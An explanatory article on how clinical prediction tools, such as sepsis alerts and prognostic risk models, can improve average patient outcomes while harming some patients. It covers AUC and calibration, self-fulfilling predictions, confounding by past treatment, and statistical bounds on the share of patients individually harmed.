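# Clinical prediction tools whose average benefit hides patients they make worse

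## How a clinical tool can help on average and harm some patients

Clinical prediction tools are computer programs that estimate a patient's likely outcome and show the estimate to the people treating that patient. Hospitals use them to warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or kidney injury, to choose who gets extra care, and sometimes to recommend a treatment. Most contain a risk model, a statistical model that estimates a patient's chance of an outcome such as sepsis or death. Developers usually judge the model by how well its estimates match what happened to past patients. Some hospitals also compare average patient outcomes with and without the tool. A tool can do well on both measures and still harm some patients.

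Doctors knew this problem from drug trials long before they had clinical prediction software. Kravitz, Duan and Braslow (2004) argued in *Evidence-based medicine, heterogeneity of treatment effects, and the trouble with averages* that a trial's average can hide large benefits for some patients, little benefit for many and harm for a few. Statisticians call an effect that differs between patients or settings a heterogeneous treatment effect. The idea also applies to software because, as Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI as an intervention*, a tool that changes what clinicians do is itself an intervention on the patient.

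### From patient data to outcome

Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) describe a complete path of this kind in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*. Their system, Sepsis Watch, went live in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in November 2018. Every five minutes it pulls new vital signs, laboratory results and drug records from the hospital's electronic record. Every hour a risk model uses these data to give each patient a score between 0 and 1. High-risk patients appear as red cards on the screen of a nurse, who also has other duties around the hospital. The nurse calls the emergency physician about each one, and the physician must review the case and agree before the patient goes on the treatment list. Staff then carry out a set of tests and drug treatments, some due within three hours and others within six. The patient's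 survival depends on this care, which comes several steps after the score.

Many hospitals send alerts straight to the treating clinicians when a rule is met or a risk model's score crosses a set threshold. Duke had tried such alerts for deteriorating patients before Sepsis Watch, and they tired the staff without improving outcomes.

False alarms are the most obvious way a prediction tool can harm patients. *Sepsis Prediction for the General Ward Setting* tested a model on the past records of 17,441 hospital stays, 557 of which involved sepsis. The model would have raised an alert in 3,532 stays, but only 388 of those involved sepsis, so about eight in nine alerts were false. A clinician who acts on a false alarm may give antibiotics or fluids to someone who does not need them. No clinician saw these alerts, so the harm here is only possible. Drug research gives firmer evidence that treating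 the wrong patients can harm them. Kent, Rothwell and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing and reporting heterogeneity in treatment effects in clinical trials*, cite drotrecogin alfa, a drug for severe sepsis. It reduced deaths overall in its main trial, but only the half of patients at high risk of dying benefited. The others risked bleeding with no survival benefit.

The same ward model missed 169 of the 557 sepsis cases. If staff take the absence of an alert to mean that a patient is well, they may check on that patient later than they would have without the tool. According to *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3*, a model might worsen outcomes by leading clinicians to withhold a useful treatment from people it places at low risk. *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems* identifies over-reliance as the danger of bedside scores. Both papers warn about false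 reassurance, but neither measures how many patients it harms.

A hospital can miss fewer cases by lowering the score at which a patient is flagged, but it then gets more false alarms. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, an alert set to the top fifth of patients by score flags 66% of those about to develop sepsis and 19% of everyone else. Setting it to the top two fifths raises those figures to 78% and 39%.

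Alerts take up attention that other patients might have had. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* reports that NEWS-2, a score nurses calculate from vital signs, can generate over 35 alerts per 100 patient-days in a typical hospital. The timing of alerts also matters. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) found that an intensive-care warning system at the University Hospital of Bern often sounded just after admission, when doctors were already at the bedside. It did so at similar rates for patients who later deteriorated and for those who stayed stable.

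It is hard to establish whether this kind of distraction harms nearby patients, and the closest evidence does not involve alerts. UChicago Medicine's *The neighborhood effect* summarises a study of nearly 84,000 ward patients. In the six hours after one patient had a cardiac arrest or an urgent transfer to intensive care, the odds of a similar crisis in another patient on the same unit rose by about 18%. The researchers suggested that the first crisis had drawn staff away, but they did not establish the cause, and a badly staffed night could produce the same pattern.

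Finally, a tool can move care from one patient to another. NewYork-Presbyterian was considering a system that would put patients who score above a threshold on a watch list. One physician assistant covers about 200 patients a shift and can check only some of them. Chan and colleagues explain the consequences with an invented example in which a clinician has time to check 10 of 100 patients. Each patient ordinarily has a 10% chance of being considered for a check, and a flag raises that to 60%. If the tool flags the 40 patients with the highest scores, the clinician will consider about 24 flagged and 6 unflagged patients. If the clinician chooses 10 of these 30 at random, one in three gets a check.

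A flagged patient's chance of a check doubles from 10% to 20%, while an unflagged patient's chance drops from 10% to about 3%. Chan and colleagues assume that the scores rank patients perfectly and that need is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so about 32 of the flagged patients and 18 of the unflagged ones need a check. The ward as a whole benefits, because the clinician now makes about 7 useful checks instead of 5, but the 18 unflagged patients in need are about two thirds less likely to get one of the 10 checks.

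### How researchers measure predictions

The statistic developers quote most often is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a risk model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 0.7 and 0.3, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.1. The patient with sepsis scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, so the AUC is 0.75.

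The AUC summarizes a tool's performance across every possible threshold, but a hospital uses only one, so a tool with a higher AUC is not necessarily more useful. Chan and colleagues compared the Epic Sepsis Model, a score available with a widely used record system, which had an AUC of 0.826, with a model they had built themselves, which had an AUC of 0.806. They then simulated a physician assistant who could check between 10 and 30 of 200 patients. Over that range, the assistant checked on average 13% more patients with sepsis in time when using the researchers' own model.

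Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which the outcome occurs. If a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk of death and about 10 of them die, it is well calibrated for those patients. A model with a high AUC can still be badly calibrated. Halving every predicted risk, for example, keeps the patients in the same order and so doesn't change the AUC, but the same 100 patients would now have a predicted risk of 5% although about 10 of them still die.

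A model may score well on both counts at the hospital where its developers built it and poorly elsewhere. Researchers check for this through external validation, which means testing a model on patients from places or periods not used to build it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) explain how to do this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*. For example, a team might test a model built on a city hospital's 2018 records by comparing its predictions for a rural hospital's 2022 patients with what happened to them. Some hospitals also run a tool in silent mode, on current patients but with its output hidden from clinicians. Joshi and colleagues cite a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants that did worse in such a test. The infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the data format had all changed.

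### What a trial adds

Validation compares a tool's predictions with what happens to patients. However carefully it is done, it cannot show how patients would fare if clinicians began acting on those predictions. Van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues stress in *From algorithms to action* (2024) that this is true even of prospective validation, in which researchers follow new patients under a plan fixed in advance.

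Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models*, show with some simple algebra what is missing. Take a model that gives one prediction per patient, and suppose that past records contain 200 deaths, 100 of them in patients for whom the model would have raised an alert. Let ρ be the factor by which the response to an alert multiplies a patient's risk of death. If ρ is the same for everyone, the expected number of deaths with the tool in use is

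200 − (1 − ρ) × 100.

A response that halves the risk (ρ = 0.5) reduces deaths to 150. A response with no effect (ρ = 1) leaves them at 200, and one that raises the risk by a fifth (ρ = 1.2) increases them to 220. The records give the 200 total deaths and the 100 that were correctly flagged, but not ρ, because nobody in them received the alert. The 100 flagged deaths are therefore only an upper limit on the lives the tool could save.

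ρ can also differ between patients. Schuler and colleagues imagine two models that each identify 100 of 200 cases. One mostly flags patients too ill for treatment to help, and the other flags patients who would respond. The two models are equally accurate on past records, but only the second is of much use.

To learn the effect of acting on the alerts, researchers need a randomised trial, which assigns the intervention by chance. A hospital group could pick 20 of 40 wards at random, switch the alerts on there, suppress them in the other 20, and count deaths in both groups. With enough wards and patients, random assignment makes the two groups similar in everything except the alerts, so a difference in deaths larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the alerts. A trial that randomises wards or groups of clinicians instead of single patients is called a cluster randomised trial.

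Many evaluations of these tools do not measure patient outcomes. *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* reviewed 44 studies, of which 22 reported better clinical outcomes, 10 reported no improvement and 12 did not evaluate outcomes. Trials that do count deaths normally report them as an average over all participants.

### An average that hides a loss

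The average treatment effect is the mean difference in outcome between using and not using a treatment or tool, across a whole population. In a hypothetical hospital, 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk of death without a certain tool. The tool cuts the risk to 8% for 900 of them but raises it to 20% for the other 100, perhaps because the treatment it prompts is dangerous for people with their condition.

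| Patients | Deaths expected without the tool | Deaths expected with the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 90 | 72 | 18 fewer |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 10 more |
| All 1,000 | 100 | 92 | 8 fewer |

The average treatment effect is a 0.8 percentage point fall in the risk of death, from 10% to 9.2%. A large enough trial would correctly show that the tool saves lives, although ten more patients in the smaller group die than before.

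The conditional average treatment effect is the same mean difference among patients who share given characteristics. *Causal Inference* (2025) gives it as E{Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x}, where Y(1) is a patient's outcome with the treatment, Y(0) is the outcome without it, and X is those characteristics. In the invented hospital, it is a fall of 2 points for the larger group and a rise of 10 points for the smaller one. Weighting each figure by its group's share of patients (0.9 × −2 + 0.1 × 10) gives the average of −0.8.

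All 1,000 patients start with the same 10% risk, so a perfectly calibrated risk model would give them all the same score. Comparing those scores with records from before the tool came into use could not identify the 100 patients the tool endangers.

Kent and colleagues published a hypothetical example in which a treatment helps on average but makes most patients worse off. The treatment cuts everyone's risk of a bad outcome by a quarter, but each year it also seriously harms 2 in every 1,000 patients. Over five years, the overall rate of bad outcomes, including these harms, falls from 9% to 7.75%. Among the quarter of patients at high risk, the rate falls from 30% to 23.5%. Among the other three quarters, it rises from 2% to 2.5%, because cutting their small risk by a quarter prevents fewer bad outcomes than the treatment causes.

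It is uncertain how often real treatments help one group and hurt another. *Dealing with heterogeneity of treatment effects* allows that effects in opposite directions may be uncommon, but Kent and colleagues' arithmetic is a reason not to rely too heavily on that. In their example, the treatment has the same relative benefit for every patient, yet a small fixed risk of harm makes it a net loss for those who had little to gain.

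### Three meanings of harm

Writers on clinical tools use the word "harm" for at least three different things. One is group harm, which means that an identifiable group of patients has a worse average outcome with the tool than without it. The 100 patients in the invented hospital suffer this kind of harm. A trial can measure it if the investigators know which group to look at and have enough patients in it.

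Individual harm means that a patient has a worse outcome than they would have had without the tool. Nobody can observe it directly, because each patient is treated only one way. Among the 900, deaths fall from 90 to 72. The tool may have saved 18 people and caused no deaths, or it may have saved 30 and caused the deaths of 12 others who would have lived. A group that benefits on average can therefore include patients the tool harmed.

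Suppose a hospital uses a tool to rank 80 patients who each need one of 50 places in a programme. Thirty will go without however the hospital ranks them. The tool harms one of those thirty only if that patient would otherwise have had a place and done better for it. But ranking a patient below people with less need is unjust even if nobody can show that the patient's health suffered.

The evidence of harm is more direct in some cases than in others. A randomised trial of kidney injury alerts measured group harm, finding more deaths at two hospitals. Audits of scores that ration extra care identify patients who were passed over, but do not by themselves establish that those patients became sicker. Tests of sepsis models on past records count missed cases and false alarms, from which researchers can only infer harm to patients.

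## Why an accurate prediction can lead to worse treatment

When a hospital checks a prediction tool already in use, a good match between predictions and patient outcomes is only limited reassurance, because clinicians may have helped cause the predicted outcomes. If a model predicts that a patient will die within months and doctors therefore withhold a treatment that would have worked, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction.

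*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when this can happen. It uses proofs and simulations, so it shows that the harm is possible but does not measure it in patients. The practice behind it is real, though. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to keep doctors from overtreating people with a poor outlook. It is unclear how many patients are exposed to this harm. Ian Simpson of the University of Edinburgh, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms* (2025), said that the British health service did not yet use such models widely.

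### The radiotherapy example

Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital wants to give it to fewer people. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the tumour's growth rate. It then treats only the patients with better predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

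As an invented example, suppose 100 patients have slow tumours and 100 have fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 60% survive six months whether or not they have radiotherapy. Of those with fast tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it.

| | Slow tumours: survive / die | Fast tumours: survive / die | Overall survival | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 / 40 | 40 / 60 | 50% | 0.60 |
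| Only slow tumours treated | 60 / 40 | 20 / 80 | 40% | 0.71 |

The AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one survivor and one patient who died, that the model ranks correctly, with ties counted as half. Many pairs tie because the model makes only two different predictions. When everyone has radiotherapy, 100 survivors and 100 deaths make 10,000 pairs. In 60 × 60 = 3,600 of them, the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 60 × 40 + 40 × 60 = 4,800 pairs, both patients had the same kind of tumour, so these pairs tie and count as 2,400. The AUC is therefore (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000 = 0.60.

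After the change there are 80 survivors and 120 deaths, which make 9,600 pairs. The model ranks 60 × 80 = 4,800 of them correctly, and 60 × 40 + 20 × 80 = 4,000 are ties. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is now (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or about 0.71. Twenty more patients have died, but a hospital that tracked only the AUC would think its model had improved.

### When harm and accuracy go together

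Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group of patients has a worse expected outcome under the new treatment rule than under the old one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC is at least as high after deployment as before.

Their theorem covers a deliberately simple setting. The model uses one feature with two values, such as slow or fast growth. Each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, and the outcome either happens or doesn't. Before clinicians had the model, they treated either everyone or no one. With it, they treat exactly those patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, which lies between the two groups' predicted chances. The mix of patients stays the same.

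Under these assumptions only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) give the full proof in a preprint of the same title. With two possible predictions, the AUC is the average of two proportions: the share of patients with the outcome who were placed in the higher group, and the share of patients without it who were placed in the lower group. In the radiotherapy example these end up at 60/80 and 80/120. Both proportions rise when the gap between the groups' outcome rates widens and fall when it narrows.

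A wider gap means either that the group with the better prognosis has improved or that the other group has got worse, depending on how patients were treated before. In the radiotherapy example, everyone had been getting the treatment, so outcomes can have changed only for the patients who lost it, and they already had the poorer prognosis. If no one had been getting radiotherapy, a wider gap would mean that the patients with the better prognosis had gained from it. The same reasoning covers every case in the theorem.

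| Whom clinicians treat with the tool | Past practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Helpful |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Helpful | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Helpful | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Helpful |

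If a treatment improves survival in both groups, reserving it for patients with good predicted survival always produces a self-fulfilling model. Whether the model is also harmful depends on whether the rule takes the treatment away from anyone. These conditions don't depend on the model's accuracy on past records, so successful external validation does not rule out harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues had already warned in *From algorithms to action* that the American Joint Committee on Cancer's checklist for endorsing risk models does not guard against this.

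The simulations covered many combinations of moderate treatment effects. Some harmful rules raised the AUC by more than 0.1, sometimes even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups.

### When a helpful tool looks wrong

A model can also become less accurate because it helps patients. Suppose the hospital in the same example had instead been giving radiotherapy to no one, so that 60% of patients with slow tumours and 20% of those with fast tumours survived. A model that predicts death now leads doctors to treat the high-risk patients, those with fast tumours. Their survival rises to 40%, and overall survival from 40% to 50%, but the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.60. The model also appears to overestimate the risk, since it predicted that 80% of the patients with fast tumours would die and only 60% did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call such a tool "beneficial self-defeating".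 A hospital that judged it on accuracy might stop using it and lose the 20 lives it was saving.

Some monitoring methods account for this feedback. For a model that predicts hospital readmission, for example, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) suggests withholding the recommended treatment from some patients so that their outcomes can serve as a comparison.

### What unchanged calibration means

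A calibration check would have revealed a problem in the original radiotherapy example, because the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% of those patients survived. But an influx of sicker patients could produce the same discrepancy. If a team responded by refitting the model to the new records, it would predict 20% survival, which would be correct as long as the hospital kept withholding radiotherapy.

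The second main result of van Amsterdam and colleagues concerns models that stay calibrated. For each group of patients,

change in outcome rate = change in treatment × effect of treatment.

If the model's predictions match the outcome rates both before and after deployment, the left-hand side is zero for both groups, so one of the factors on the right must also be zero. This means each group either gets the same treatment as before or the treatment makes no difference to it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions.

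That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the result covers only the outcome that the model predicts. If the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients with slow tumours, survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, the model would have remained perfectly calibrated, and a hundred patients would have avoided the side effects.

### How past treatment distorts predicted risk

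A model can also mislead because of the care patients were getting when its developers collected the data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of records, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method.

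Another program in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, but it arose because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Treating them as outpatients because of their low predicted risk would have taken that care away.

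The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also linked asthma to lower risk. They knew ways to correct this, but had no way to find other patterns like it inside the networks, so they used logistic regression for patients instead. They therefore anticipated the harm but never measured it. When Caruana and colleagues trained a newer, readable model on 9,847 patients from the project, it also linked asthma to lower risk. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspected the same cause.

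If hospitals had acted on these scores, more asthma patients would probably have died than the model predicted, and its AUC would probably have fallen. That loss of accuracy would have been a sign of harm, not of benefit as it was in the opposite case.

The pneumonia model predicted risk under the care hospitals gave at the time. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "causal blind spots" for the ways such predictions mislead people who read them as the risk with or without a treatment. Many developers ignore treatment. QRISK3, which doctors in the United Kingdom use when deciding whether to offer statins, estimates a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, but some people in the records used to build it started taking statins during those ten years. A patient may get a low score because similar people took statins, and could be at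 higher risk without them.

Adding treatment to the model as a predictor does not solve the problem. The PREDICT model, built on records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, includes whether a person takes blood pressure medication. Van Geloven and colleagues entered a 75-year-old woman who smokes, takes the medication and has a systolic blood pressure of 120. Her predicted five-year risk of cardiovascular disease was 15%, but it fell to 11% when they changed the entry to no medication. The lower figure is not a reason for her to stop taking her tablets, because doctors prescribe them to people with health problems, such as previous high blood pressure, that raise the risk but are not included in the model.

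A model built only on people not taking the medication would give her roughly the same misleading 11%, because those people were healthier to begin with. It is also common to build models only on treated patients. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models for extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 studies used only patients who had received the treatment, although the stated main aim of 11 of them was to help decide who should start it.

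A model may also include a consequence of the thing a decision-maker wants to change. An analysis of more than 17 million British adults appeared to show that smokers were less likely than non-smokers to die of COVID-19. One likely reason is that the model included lung diseases, which smoking can cause, and so hid part of smoking's effect. Its developers warned against interpreting the result as causal, but French policymakers nearly left smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people.

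### How far the theorem reaches

In the theorem's setting, a tool that harms one group also worsens the average outcome, because nothing changes for the other group. A trial that compared average survival could therefore detect the harm. If past treatment varied, however, the average can hide it. Suppose radiotherapy raises survival by 20 points in both groups, from 40% to 60% for slow tumours and from 20% to 40% for fast ones, and doctors used to treat a random half of each group. Survival was then 50% and 30%. With the tool, doctors treat every patient with a slow tumour and none with a fast one, so survival rises to 60% in the first group and falls to 20% in the second. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71, but overall survival stays at 40%. A trial would show no average effect, although ten more of every hundred patients with fast tumours die.

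Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave varied past treatment and richer sets of features to future work. For models with many features, part of the answer follows from Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, who studied how an intervention distorts the AUC in a randomised trial. Their formula also works if the intervention is the use of the tool itself. Rearranged, it gives

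change in AUC = [C − (p₁ − p₀)(1 − p₀ − p₁)(A − 0.5)] / [p₁(1 − p₁)].

Here p₀ and p₁ are the outcome rates without and with the tool, and A is the AUC without the tool. C is the covariance between a patient's position in the model's ranking (from 0 to 1) and the tool's effect on that patient's chance of the outcome. In the original radiotherapy example, C is 0.025, and the formula gives a rise in AUC of 0.108, from 0.60 to 0.71.

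C is a single number for the whole population. If the outcome is survival, gains among the patients ranked highest and losses among those ranked lowest both increase C, so a rise in the AUC doesn't show which occurred. Losses spread evenly along the ranking add nothing to C, and a tool could harm a small, scattered group with little change in its AUC.

Calibration also becomes less informative when a model has many features. The proof about calibration relies on each group having its own score, but in such a model different kinds of patients can share a predicted survival of 40%. If survival rises to 50% for half of them and falls to 30% for the other half, the model still looks perfectly calibrated.

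Clinicians also do not always follow a tool's advice. In *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a clinician uses a recommendation, whether the clinician follows it, and whether the patient then gets the intended treatment. They point out that the same adherence rate can lead to different outcomes, depending on which patients' recommendations clinicians override.

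In the original radiotherapy example, suppose doctors override the tool for 40 of the 200 patients. If all 40 have fast tumours and get radiotherapy, about 28 of the 100 patients with fast tumours survive instead of 20. If all 40 have slow tumours and go without radiotherapy, the overrides save no one. In both cases, adherence is 80% and more patients die than before doctors used the tool, yet the AUC rises from 0.60, to 0.66 in the first case and 0.71 in the second.

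### Predicting the outcome under each treatment

Van Geloven and colleagues recommend that a model meant to guide a treatment decision estimate the patient's risk under each option. They call this prediction under interventions. Such a model would give a patient with a fast tumour a 40% chance of survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it, and a patient with a slow tumour 60% either way. A doctor with these figures would have no reason to withhold radiotherapy from the patients with fast tumours. Uplift models predict only the difference between the two figures.

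The necessary data are hard to get. The imaginary hospital had treated everyone, so its records contained no untreated patients, and no statistical method could have recovered the 20% from them. When records include both treated and untreated patients, researchers have to assume that they have measured everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They cannot confirm this from the records alone. They also need to define the treatment precisely, use predictors measured before it begins, and start follow-up at the time of the treatment decision.

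Randomised trials remove most of the problem, but many are small and admit only certain kinds of patients. When participants stop a long treatment or drop out, researchers again have to make assumptions about why.

Testing such a model is harder than testing an ordinary one because no patient can be observed both with and without treatment. For people who start taking statins, *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) estimates when each would have had the outcome without the drug, then checks the model's ranking and calibration against these estimated times. If the estimates rest on a wrong assumption about how well statins work, a poor model could look accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues still regard a cluster randomised trial as the best way to test whether a model of this kind improves patients' outcomes.

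## How far data can show the number of patients harmed

Even a perfect randomised trial cannot show how many patients a tool made worse off, because nobody can observe how a patient treated with the tool would have done without it. Statisticians call this unobserved result the counterfactual outcome.

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) describes an imaginary drug trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on anyone, or it may save 10% of patients and kill a different 10%. Both possibilities fit the results equally well, and a larger trial would not show which is true.

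### Bounds from a trial

The survival rates rule out some possibilities. Suppose each patient has a fixed outcome with the tool and a fixed outcome without it. Patients then fall into four groups, and the letters stand for each group's share of the population.

| | Would survive without the tool | Would die without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive with the tool | a (unaffected) | b (saved) |
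| Would die with the tool | h (harmed) | d (unaffected) |

The survival rate with the tool is s₁ = a + b, and without it s₀ = a + h. Subtracting one from the other gives h = (s₀ − s₁) + b. Since b cannot be negative, h is at least s₀ − s₁, and it cannot be below zero either. The harmed patients would all survive without the tool, so h is at most s₀. They would all die with it, so h is also at most 1 − s₁. Together these give

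max(0, s₀ − s₁) ≤ h ≤ min(s₀, 1 − s₁).

If 90% of patients survive without the tool and 92% survive with it, the tool could harm anywhere from 0% to 8% of them. It could save 2% and harm nobody, or save 10% and harm 8%, in which case every patient who died with the tool would have lived without it. The 900 patients in the invented hospital who benefited on average had these survival rates, so the tool could have caused anywhere from none to all of their 72 deaths.

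### Splitting patients into groups

In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) calls h, the share of patients harmed, the "fraction negatively affected". He proves that even unlimited trial data can determine its exact value only in unusual cases, where all patients with the same recorded characteristics would have the same outcome under at least one of the two options. Otherwise, researchers can only find bounds on h. They get the tightest bounds by calculating them separately for each group of patients who share those characteristics, then averaging them, weighted by group size.

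In the invented hospital, overall survival rises from 90% to 90.8%. If the patients aren't split into groups, the share harmed could be anything from 0% to 9.2%. But among the 100 patients whom the tool endangers, survival falls from 90% to 80%, so at least 10 of them must have been harmed, which is 1% of all 1,000 patients. A trial can prove that a tool harmed individuals only by finding a group that does worse on average with it.

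Splitting patients into groups does not change the upper bound in that example, but it can when the groups have very different outlooks. Suppose a tool raises survival from 10% to 12% in the sicker half of a trial's patients and from 90% to 92% in the other half. Overall survival rises from 50% to 52%, so up to 48% of patients could have been harmed. When the halves are considered separately, at most 10% of the sicker half could have been harmed, because only 10% would have survived without the tool, and at most 8% of the other half, because only 8% died with it. The upper bound for the whole trial falls to 9%.

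The same arithmetic applies to a 2021 trial of kidney injury alerts. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that the trial found higher death rates with the alerts at non-teaching hospitals. Within 14 days, 8.6% of patients at those hospitals died without an alert and 15.6% died with one. Taken at face value, these rates mean that the alerts harmed at least 7% of patients there, and at most 15.6%. Those hospitals had 13% of the trial's patients, so that is at least 0.9% of all patients in the trial, even if the alerts harmed nobody elsewhere.

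This calculation ignores sampling error. The true difference in death rates could be smaller than 7 points, and the minimum harm would then be smaller too. Splitting patients into many small groups makes the problem worse. Even if a tool has no effect, some groups will have more deaths with it by chance, and adding up those apparent extra deaths gives a minimum harm above zero. Kallus developed a method for estimating the bounds from many patient characteristics. When its predictions of patients' outcomes are wrong, the bounds tend to be too wide rather than too narrow.

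A hospital might try to avoid harm by giving each group the option with the better average outcome for that group. Kallus shows that data can never prove that such a policy gives any patient the option that is worse for them, but can rarely rule it out.

### Adding data on patients' own choices

Mueller and Pearl narrow the bounds on the share of patients harmed by combining a trial with a survey of patients who chose their own treatment. In their invented example, 49% of men with a deadly disease survive if a trial assigns them a drug, and 21% survive if it does not. The trial alone puts the share harmed between 0% and 21%. In the survey, 70% of men choose the drug, and 70% survive, both among those who choose it and among those who avoid it.

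Of all men, 70% choose the drug and 70% of those survive, which is 49% of all men. Survival among men given the drug in the trial is also 49%, so the men who would have avoided the drug must all die if they take it. Without it, 70% of these men survive, which is 21% of all men. The drug therefore harms exactly 21% of men, and similar steps show that it saves 49%. Women have the same results in the trial, but only 27% of those who choose the drug survive. By the same kind of calculation, the drug saves 28% of women and harms none.

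These results hold only if the trial and the survey cover the same kind of people, and those people respond to the drug in the same way in both settings. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, consider this highly implausible. They cite TARGET, an arthritis study that compared lumiracoxib with naproxen at some centres and with ibuprofen at others. The two parts had nearly identical protocols, but their patients differed from the start, and even those taking lumiracoxib had different outcomes in the two parts.

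According to Mueller and Pearl, only counterfactual reasoning can reveal the 21%. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, answer that an ordinary comparison of averages reveals the same harm if it accounts for what patients would have chosen. Among men who would avoid the drug, 70% survive without it and none survive with it. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, in general, combined data of this kind establish individual harm exactly when they show that treatment worsens the average outcome among those who would choose it or among those who would avoid it.

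### A formal definition of individual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, such as a placebo or standard care. If U measures how good an outcome is for the patient, y is the actual outcome and y* the outcome under the default, then

harm = the expected value of max(0, U(y*) − U(y)).

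We take the expectation because y* is uncertain. Cases where the patient did better than under the default count as zero, so benefits to some patients cannot cancel harm to others. If only survival matters and the default is care without the tool, the expected harm across all patients is h.

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both give 80% survival, but the first harms nobody, while the second harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered without it. Calculating these harm rates requires knowing how the treatments work. A trial of either one would show survival rising from 50% to 80%, which is compatible with the treatment harming anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients.

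They also propose giving harm extra weight in decisions. With a "harm aversion" of λ, a doctor should treat only if the expected benefit is more than 1 + λ times the expected harm. When λ is zero, this means choosing the option with the better average outcome. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) interprets Mueller and Pearl's approach as a rule of this kind.

### Whether individual harm should guide decisions

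Mueller and Pearl argue that people reasonably care about more than averages. Suppose a drug relieves pain and leaves the death rate at 10%. If it has no other effect, anyone in pain would want it. If it saves the 10% who would have died without it but kills a different 10%, Mueller and Pearl expect people with mild pain to refuse it. But in both cases, a patient who doesn't know how the drug would affect them has a 90% chance of survival with or without it, so refusing it would not make them safer.

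Their argument is stronger for research. If doctors knew that a drug was killing 21% of men, they would have good reason to look for a way to identify those men. Withholding the drug from them would raise survival among all men from 49% to 70%. But once doctors had a reliable marker, comparing average outcomes among men with and without the marker would lead to the same decision.

Dawid and Senn's main objection is that harm aversion leads to more deaths. Suppose a drug saves 49% of men and harms 21%, and a doctor cannot tell which men it would harm. If the doctor requires the benefit to be more than three times the harm, he withholds the drug, and 21% of men survive instead of 49%. Whatever information is available about patients, choosing the option with the better average outcome produces the most recoveries. Dawid and Senn also doubt that it makes sense to speak of a patient's outcome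 under a treatment they never had, since nobody can ever learn it.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, argue that causing a death can be worse than failing to prevent one. They prove that preferences of this kind can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if a person ranks what would have happened under each option as well as what did happen. This answers the charge that such preferences are incoherent, but not Dawid and Senn's point that fewer patients survive when decisions follow them.

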